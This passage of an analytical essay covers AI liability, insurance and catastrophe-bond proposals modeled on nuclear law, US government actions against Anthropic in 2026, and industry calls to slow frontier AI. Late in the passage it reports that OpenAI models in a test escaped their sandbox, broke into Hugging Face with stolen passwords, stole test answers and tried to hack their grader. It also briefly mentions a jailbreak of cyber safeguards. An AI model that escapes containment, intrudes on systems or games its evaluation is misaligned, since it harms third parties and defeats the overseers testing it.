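Estimates of the subsidy also depend on whether an economist measures the expected damage or the price of insuring against it. Investors who take on the risk of rare disasters typically charge two to five times the expected loss, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), so the subsidy looks several times larger when measured by what a private insurer would charge. All of these difficulties would be worse for AI, which has no equivalent of reactor-years for estimating how often accidents happen.

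### Did sharing the bill make reactors safer?

The act creates a lot of moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss. If a company that owns one reactor causes $100 billion of damage, it owes the public $166 million, or less than 0.2% of the total. A careful company with one reactor on the other side of the country owes the same amount.

Nuclear operators still have strong incentives to avoid accidents. A meltdown destroys the owner's reactor, which may be worth billions of dollars, and federal inspectors can close a badly run plant long before an accident happens. AI developers lack the first of these incentives, because a terrorist who uses a model to make a virus leaves the model intact. The developer can go on selling it unless a court, a government or its customers intervene.

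The shared bill also gives each owner a reason to watch the others. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams inspect and grade every plant about every two years, and chief executives see one another's grades. A low grade can also raise a plant's premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes an example of this pressure in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After regulators closed the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, INPO condemned the utility's management, and the utility's president and chairman soon left.

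Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government also tightened its rules after 1979, and a plant that runs without interruption earns more. Neither INPO nor the government noticed that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaving only a thin lining. Workers at the plant found the damage in 2002.

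The shared bill probably wasn't what made the utilities watch each other. Congress introduced retrospective premiums in 1975, but the utilities created INPO only after an accident had frightened the public. The bill was then $5 million per reactor. Today's bill is larger but still a weak motive. If each of the other 94 reactors has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that triggers the full premium, an owner's expected cost is about $156,000 a year per reactor. If the same accident led the government to close every plant, the owner of a $3 billion reactor would expect to lose $2.8 million a year. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, so owners have reason to fear such a closure.

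### Four proposals for AI

Several writers want to apply parts of this arrangement to AI. Under shared residual liability, frontier developers would together pay the damages from a catastrophe that the responsible developer could not afford to cover. Under compulsory insurance, each developer would have to buy cover before releasing a model. Catastrophe bonds would pass some of the cost to investors, who would lose their money if a defined disaster happened. The government could also become the insurer of last resort and cover losses that no private party can.

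The table assumes that a court holds one developer responsible for all the harm, and that the developer has about $225 billion in cash, roughly what Anthropic had after its share sale. The developer could raise more only if investors still trusted it.

| Proposal | $10 billion of harm | $1 trillion of harm | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | The developer pays everything | The developer pays $225 billion and its rivals owe $775 billion | Nobody pays |
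| Compulsory insurance, with $0.5 billion of cover | Insurers pay $0.5 billion and the developer pays the rest | Insurers pay $0.5 billion, the developer pays $225 billion, and victims bear the rest | Nobody pays |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors pay $0.5 billion, or perhaps $5 billion in a larger market, and the developer pays the rest | Investors pay at most $5 billion, the developer pays $225 billion, and victims bear the rest | Nobody pays |
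| State as insurer of last resort | The developer and its insurers pay | Taxpayers cover what the developer and its insurers cannot | Nobody pays afterwards, but developers could pay fees in advance |

Developers could combine these. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes private insurance, an industry pool, and federal cover for losses above both. Stetler's pool would handle frequent, smaller losses, though, while the nuclear pool exists for rare, large ones. The 2026 report by Trout and colleagues considers all four. Its contributors include insurers and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

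### Making rivals pay

Ben Gil Friedman models his version of shared residual liability on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay claims against an insurer that fails. One useful difference from the nuclear scheme is that rivals would normally pay only after the responsible developer had nothing left. A developer that did $10 billion of damage would therefore bear all of it if it could, which Friedman compares to a deductible.

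Rival AI developers would have far more at stake than reactor owners do. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and four others would split the unpaid $775 billion. Each of the four would expect to lose $194 million a year, so it would gain by spending up to that amount to remove the danger. This money could pay for a well-staffed inspection body. Friedman also suggests that developers might share tools for controlling AI systems, which now earn them little, and proposes an antitrust exemption to let them make safety agreements without fear of prosecution.

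Shared liability affects racing less directly. A developer bankrupted by its own disaster loses nothing more when its rivals also pay, so the rule barely changes what it stands to lose from its own haste. It would also owe its share of a rival's disaster whether or not it had slowed down, so that cost doesn't affect its choice, as in David Tan's race model. Shared liability helps when companies can slow down together. Each would lose more if everyone raced, so a joint slowdown would be worth more to all of them, and inspectors inside each company could confirm that it was happening.

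The practical difficulties are serious. When the utilities founded INPO, most of them sold power in separate territories, so a visiting engineer from another company was no threat. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. A bill for $775 billion could also bankrupt several careful companies. Friedman worries about bankrupting even the company that caused the harm, since a less scrupulous competitor might buy its staff and technology, and so considers letting rivals contribute sooner, as a loan that the company must repay. Foreign developers would probably stay outside the scheme, which would give them a cost advantage.

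Friedman would set each company's share by its riskiness, using a formula based on factors such as computing power and revenue. Because these factors measure size, a developer that doubled its spending on precautions would owe the same amount unless the formula also used safety inspections.

Nobody pays a residual until a court has found someone liable for the original harm. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law to keep AI safe, but legal experts say it is still unclear whether developers or their customers are responsible. Congress settled that question for reactors by making the owner liable for everything.

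### Insurance and its critics

Insurers sell far less cover for AI than even a $10 billion disaster would require. According to the CSIS think-tank report *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and specialist policies for other companies stopped at $25 million to $50 million. More than 60 American insurers had filed to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers normally rely on their customers' losses being independent, but a model that thousands of firms use could fail for all of them at once.

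Insurance is possible without an accident record, though the lack of one is a real problem. Insurers offered $60 million in coverage for reactors in 1957, when the commercial industry had no record. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Trout and colleagues would also use performance tests of AI systems, much as insurers use simulated break-ins to judge a company's computer security.

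These methods should work for failures that testers can provoke, but they are weaker for a model that behaves well until it has the power to do serious harm. An insurer's evidence about AI may also be out of date before the policy expires, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can do alone has been doubling about every four months, while reactor designs change over decades.

People who want compulsory insurance care at least as much about preventing accidents as about compensating victims. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout, who has since joined a company that sells AI insurance, argues that insurers can act partly as regulators, alongside the government. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers, charge the risky ones more and refuse the worst. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own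 Referees* gives the example of American car insurers, who fund the institute that rates cars in crash tests.

Insurance can also increase risk, because an insured company has less to lose from an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a later article by Trout, weighs this moral hazard against the insurer's efforts to prevent losses. Trout expects insurers to be most effective against disasters that hurt bystanders, who aren't customers and so can't put pressure on the company by taking their business elsewhere.

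Cyber insurance is a discouraging example. In a 2025 study summarized by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and generous terms, checked customers' security superficially, and paid ransoms that helped fund more attacks. An insurer that demanded better security could lose the customer to one that didn't.

Trout would avoid that competition by legally requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual like the reactor owners'. The law would also bar captives, subsidiaries that a company sets up to insure itself, because they bring in no outside money or inspectors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that such a mutual enforce standards, review incidents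 and pay for safety research.

This is a good reply to the cybersecurity evidence. CSIS objects that Price–Anderson covers about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, while businesses use AI everywhere. That is a problem for insuring those businesses, but there are fewer frontier developers than reactors, and a single insurer could examine each one closely.

Trout's mutual would have little incentive to prevent the largest disasters unless it stood to lose a lot of money. An insurer with a $500 million limit loses the same amount whether the harm is $500 million or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to keep the harm from growing beyond its limit. Its inspectors would reasonably focus on frequent losses such as fraud and data leaks. The mutual would be more useful if its members had to contribute tens of billions of dollars, which the largest developers could now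 afford.

### Selling the risk to investors

Investors could supply some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers describes a version for AI in which investors buy the bond and a separate legal entity holds their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors yearly interest. If a defined disaster happens, the entity releases the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.

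The proposal assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money each year and demand an extra return of four to six times that, so the bonds would pay 10% to 14% interest. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million. The market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within a few years, which would cover at most half of a $10 billion disaster.

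An independent index would grade each developer's safety, and safer developers would pay less interest on their bonds. This reward would be tiny at first. On $100 million of bonds, the difference between 10% and 14% interest is $4 million a year, while Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in a single quarter. The published grade might matter more than the interest, since customers, journalists and regulators could read it.

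AI Frontiers also argues that bond prices could reveal the danger, because bonds that nobody buys would suggest that AI is riskier than developers admit. But investors might avoid the bonds for other reasons. A disaster that triggered them would probably also sink AI shares, so investors would lose on both at once. Trout and colleagues add that investors know much less about the models than developers do, and that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cybersecurity market. Bond prices, like share prices, would also leave out the risk of extinction.

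Lawyers would have to define in advance what counts as a disaster. A court ruling is an accurate but slow trigger for payment. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a set amount of resources, would release the money quickly but might not occur in the disaster that actually happens. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the same difficulty for public schemes, which would have to define an insurable "AI incident". After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses.

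### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments already insure against trillion-dollar disasters in practice, because none would leave the victims with nothing. Developers and investors know this, so the unspoken promise creates moral hazard, and the state gets nothing in return. Trout and colleagues argue that an explicit promise would let the government charge for its cover and require security measures and openness from developers. Under Price–Anderson, the US government has charged reactor owners fees and has so far made a small profit.

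Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes requiring developers to buy government insurance against disasters that no private insurer can cover, at a price that reflects the risk of their own models. Officials would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers' own staff, using a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. The fees could fund safety research.

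This is the only one of the four proposals that could make a company take the risk of extinction into account, because the company would pay in advance. In the invented example, a company gains $50 billion by rushing and a correct fee would be $200 billion, so the company would hold back, as its government would want.

The weakness is that the survey could produce a fee no government would collect. Suppose experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%, spread evenly over twenty years. Counting only American lives, at $10 million each, the fair fee for the whole industry would be about $8.5 trillion a year, more than a quarter of US output. Legislators would either ban the most dangerous work or bargain their way to a far lower fee that had little to do with the size of the risk. Even a low fee would encourage caution, though, if it rose when a company took more risk.

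The Department of Energy handles the same problem without fees. Price–Anderson makes the department cover all the liability of the contractors who run its nuclear facilities, up to $16.6 billion per accident. In exchange, the department can fine them for safety violations, and people who knowingly and willfully break the rules can go to prison. These penalties can apply before any accident, so they can deter contractors who won't have to pay for one.

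### Whether a backstop would speed the race

Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act to get reactors built, and the industry still says it could not build new ones without it. A similar law for AI would probably speed up development too. CSIS supports one partly for that reason, because it thinks the lack of insurance is unintentionally slowing American AI. It borrows a rough sketch from Trout and colleagues, in which a company's own insurance would cover about $500 million, an industry pool in the low tens of billions would cover losses above that, and the government would cover losses beyond the pool.

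The liability cap would be the most dangerous part of the Act to copy for AI. In 1957, utilities could not have paid for the worst accident, so capping their liability weakened deterrence relatively little. AI developers are much richer. If a law capped Anthropic's liability at $25 billion, its share of the losses from Dean Ball's imagined cyberattack would fall from 30% to 0.5%. The company in the invented example, which gains $50 billion from going fast, would come out ahead even if the catastrophe were certain, unless it faced other penalties from customers, regulators or its own conscience.

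Even a backstop without a liability cap weakens caution if the cover is cheap. Trout and colleagues cite evidence of moral hazard in the US terrorism insurance program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they describe the program as a plain subsidy. CSIS therefore wants public money to start only after industry money runs out, and would delay the backstop until the government has collected data on AI accidents. It adds that a backstop would cost nothing if private insurers could cover the losses. Even then, the promise of public money can change how much risk people take.

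The strongest argument for a backstop is that it would keep businesses running in the months after a disaster. When insurers stopped covering terrorism in 2001, airlines had to ground planes and developers halted large building projects, because their contracts required insurance. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of output if insurers withdrew in the same way. But a backstop would also remove one of the few things that might automatically slow AI down after a serious warning, which people who want a slower pace might prefer to keep.

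A government could pay victims at once, then recover the money from the developer and then from its rivals, up to everything they own. Victims would not have to wait for a bankruptcy court, and developers would still stand to lose their companies. Developers have little reason to lobby for this version, since Price–Anderson appealed to utilities by limiting what they could lose.

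## The US government's 2026 actions against Anthropic

Liability and insurance change what a developer pays for taking risks. A government can also order a developer to stop, and in 2026 the United States used national security powers against Anthropic twice. In February and March, it tried to cut the company off from federal business because Anthropic would not let the military use its models without restrictions. In June, an export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models. The first action punished Anthropic for being cautious, which shows that a state is not simply a more careful version of a company.

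### The Pentagon's demand

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

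That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to a different supplier if it wanted one.

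Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security needs. The second threat implied that the government needed Claude, although the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use.

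Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, the older of which Congress passed in 2010 to protect military computer systems from sabotage. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the government had never publicly applied the label to an American company before.

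### What each side stood to lose

The contract was worth $200 million in total, about what Anthropic earned in one day of the third quarter. The boycott was a much larger threat. Anthropic told the court that a lasting ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the contract. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company because they were worried about the designation. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

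If Anthropic had counted only these sums, it would have signed. But it was also counting an externality, because most of the harm it feared would have fallen on people who could never make it pay, such as Americans under surveillance or civilians a weapon killed by mistake. Refusing was in its own interest too, since its staff and customers expected it to keep its word. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the dispute advertised Anthropic as a company people could trust, and that its valuation more than doubled between February and late May, to $965 billion. Fast-growing revenue probably explains most of that rise, but the refusal clearly didn't ruin the company.

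The Pentagon was worried about losing control of its own operations. Emil Michael, the official who wrote its case against Anthropic, warned that the company could disable or alter a model in the middle of a war. Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto over the military. There is a reasonable democratic argument for this position, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. It would also be odd if every company that sold equipment to an army could decide which battles it was used in. But Anthropic had set its limits openly and in advance, in a contract, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else.

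OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic collapsed, and Amodei told his employees that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". If other developers accept the terms that Anthropic refused, its refusal prevents little of the harm it feared. A company that slows down alone in a race faces the same problem.

The government also had to replace a tool it relied on. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* reported that the US relied heavily on Claude for targeting during its operation against Iran, in which it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Officials accepted this trouble during a war, so they evidently cared a great deal about having a supplier that set no limits.

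### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. By then the government had stopped relying on Michael's warning about interference during a war. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model after delivering it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

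Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic, but not to organize a boycott. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

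The second case, under a broader 2018 law, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

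On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law as covering the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product so that it fails. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important military operations to fail.

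Every supplier's models carry that risk. At a hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions would fit OpenAI's models too. The Pentagon also tests each new version of Claude before using it, which should catch many failures of this kind.

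Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, likewise objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what could make them a risk.

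The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The laws define the risk differently, and the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Lin also ruled on Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott, while the appeals court dealt only with the formal exclusion from military systems. The courts do disagree about motive, as the majority decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI.

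The majority has a point, because Anthropic had argued publicly for AI safety for years without losing its clearance for secret work. But a contract dispute explains only why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, not why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. The best explanation is that officials wanted unrestricted military use of AI, and that anger at Anthropic's public refusal made the punishment so broad. Just Security similarly argues that courts should defer to a judgment that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military work but look harder at a designation that serves as punishment.

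Anthropic, not the government, argued that Anthropic's product was too unreliable for the job, so this dispute is a poor example of a government correcting for a risk that a company had given too little weight.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. On November 20, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

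### The order of June 12

The second episode began when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar every foreign national from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, but Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users at once, so it switched off both models for everyone.

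Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in this case those against helping with cyberattacks. The White House called it "very serious" but classified the evidence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no details. The company had reviewed a demonstration of what it believed was the same jailbreak, and found that the model had identified only minor, already known software flaws, which rival models could also find. Anthropic added that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. It thought recalling every model with a weakness this narrow would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

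Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. Chris Wysopal, who signed it, pointed out that companies use these models to find flaws in their own software, so removing them also hurts defenders. These experts had not seen the classified evidence, which could be worse than the public account. But the government could have answered them by showing the evidence to a few cleared specialists and letting them report whether it justified a recall.

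The complaint apparently came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Media reports said that Amazon's researchers had found the weakness and that Amazon took it to the White House. Amazon also sells rival models, and some analysts told Roytburg that it had reason to welcome a setback for the leading developer, but this motive seems unlikely to fully explain the complaint. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, and more than half of its record profit in the previous quarter came from that investment, so damaging Anthropic would have been expensive. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also reports that at least six companies raised the matter with senior officials within a day.

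Amazon's role shows a difficulty with having AI companies inspect one another, as nuclear utilities do. A rival may know enough to spot a real danger and still profit from reporting it. A government that receives such a report needs its own experts to judge it.

The government wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak before it restored access, and both models were still offline a week after the order. The suspension was temporary, and Anthropic released newer versions of Fable and Mythos in November.

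### Was the suspension worth its cost?

Anthropic expected revenue of about $10.9 billion for the quarter. If a fifth of its sales depended on the two models, a week offline would have cost it roughly $170 million. If its customers lost the same amount, the combined loss would have been about $340 million. A government that feared a $100 billion cyberattack should accept that loss if the week offline made the attack at least 0.34 percentage points less likely.

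That is a fairly low standard, and it is the strongest argument for the order. If victims could not prove that Anthropic's model had made the difference in such an attack, the company would pay for only part of the damage. It might well keep selling a risky model when the country would be better off without it. Anthropic also admitted that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually.

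The case depends on how much danger the order removed. If an attacker could get the same help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as Anthropic said, Δp was close to zero and the country bore the order's harms for almost no gain in safety. To justify the order, the government would have needed evidence that Fable was unusually dangerous, and it published none.

The order's design also suggests that officials were motivated more by rivalry with other countries than by a wish to protect the public from an unsafe product. Only foreigners lost access to Fable, although an American criminal could misuse it as easily as a foreign one. The order shut out allies too, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. But officials may have chosen export controls because they could use them immediately, whereas no general law let them recall an AI model.

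The order seems more likely to have come from real alarm, made worse by distrust, than from a plan to punish Anthropic. Some evidence does point to retaliation. The order came only three months after the designation, and Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon "forever". But the company's relations with the rest of the government had been improving. In April, Amodei and White House officials had discussed using an earlier Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. The complaint also came from outside the government. The classified evidence could strengthen or weaken the case for retaliation.

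The order cost Anthropic sales and raised doubts among investors shortly before its share sale. Its customers lost a tool they were using, and some of its staff lost access to models they had helped to build. The Commerce Department lost almost nothing. Officials can impose losses on a company and its customers without bearing them, just as a company can impose risks on strangers. If the order was a mistake, no one in the government would have to compensate Anthropic or its customers.

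### Stopping a developer without owning it

In both episodes the government exerted control over Anthropic without owning any shares in it, which some writers call "soft nationalization". This kind of control has clear limits. Officials could cut Anthropic off from customers within hours, but they could not make it supply the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

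Challenging such an order takes far longer than issuing one. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and complied that evening. Its lawsuits over the Pentagon's designation took about six months to produce two main rulings, which conflicted. The Washington court accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections afterward. A government facing a real emergency needs to act quickly, but a company that has done nothing wrong may lose much of its business before a judge can help it.

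Neither action did much to slow the development of more capable AI. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that a proper pause would apply to building the next model, start before release and follow a rule the company had accepted in advance. The June order applied to models that Anthropic had already released, and the company could keep training new ones. The order may have slowed research a little by keeping foreign employees away from the best models, since Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the new code in Anthropic's own software. Rival developers faced no such restriction and could keep selling their models.

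An order that falls on one developer can make the race worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company loses much less by slowing down when its rival slows down too. Anthropic's customers could move to competitors whose models, according to Anthropic, had the same weakness. David Linthicum, a technology analyst who spoke to Roytburg, expected that OpenAI might now hesitate before a release, which would slow the industry somewhat. He also expected some foreign customers to turn to developers in their own countries, including China.

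Unlike strict liability, the threat of another order gives developers little reason to do safety work. If every model has some jailbreak and officials don't say which jailbreaks matter, extra testing gives a developer little protection from a recall. Keeping on good terms with the president might protect it better. Large developers would then have a reason to spend more on lobbying and to avoid arguing publicly with the government about how dangerous their products are.

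A published standard would help with both problems. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical evidence. Only weeks before the June order, the Trump administration had moved the other way, signing an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing or approval for AI models. It had withdrawn a stricter draft for fear of slowing the US in its race with China. Its general policy favored speed, but it was willing to stop one company's best product overnight without stating the standard the next product would have to meet.

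## The September 2026 call to slow down and the White House accord

When the US government stopped Anthropic's two best models in June, every other developer could continue. Over the next three months, many of the people who build frontier models asked the government for a way to slow all the leading developers at once. The government declined, and in September six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety checks instead.

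### What the companies asked for

On July 28, about 1,200 employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing the whole frontier. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the option of one.

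A security breach had alarmed them. During an internal test, two OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for running software, and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They used stolen passwords and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

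In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. On September 12, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had begun to build the next generation of AI, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His second was the Hugging Face attack, in which the models' agents worked as a swarm, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

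In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown would be pointless because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers could learn a lot in an extra year or two.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
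2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they comply.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably within days, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). The headline of Gibson (2026), *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, overstated their commitment, because legally neither could promise the other anything.

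The Hugging Face attack also explains why the companies became worried in 2026 about their own losses. When a developer's models escape from its own test, the developer is obviously responsible. OpenAI already faces a class action over the breach, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs say the models' autonomy is no defense. The richest developers could also pay most of a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars. So the disaster Amodei described is one of the few large ones for which a developer's internalized share might be high.

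### Wanting a rule and refusing to go first

President Trump refused to slow the industry down, citing competition with China. His AI adviser, David Sacks, refused to give the companies the antitrust protection they would need to slow down by agreement.

Companies that wanted to go slower did not do so on their own because a lone slowdown affects a company very differently from a joint one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the leading developers spread the next year's progress over eighteen months. Anthropic earns $10 billion less, and the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the company falls by 2 percentage points. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, the lower risk is worth $30 billion to Anthropic's owners, so they come out $20 billion ahead.

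If Anthropic slows down alone, its rivals carry on, so the risk falls by only 0.3 percentage points, which is worth $4.5 billion to its owners. If it loses its place at the front and a fifth of its value, they lose $300 billion. They would therefore vote for the joint slowdown but against the solo one, even though their view of the danger is the same in both cases.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, likewise wrote in a comment on the July statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted a neutral, government-backed body that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

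Timing matters because each company would gain by breaking the agreement first, and would gain more if nobody noticed. Coverage also matters because a capable rival outside the rule can take the customers that the others give up, which brings the others' incentives closer to those of a company slowing down alone.

The government had shown that it would slow individual companies. Nolan reports that after the Anthropic order, officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because the model had similar abilities. The government may stop a developer's product at any time, and the developer still cannot count on its rivals stopping too.

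### Why antitrust law matters

Companies can sometimes cooperate without a government making them. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, two companies can keep each other to a slow pace if each quickly sees what the other does. But real companies would have to agree on how slowly to go, and discussing that is legally risky under American law.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to release fewer or weaker models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, which courts usually condemn without asking whether it did any good. Managers who make such agreements can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times what they lost.

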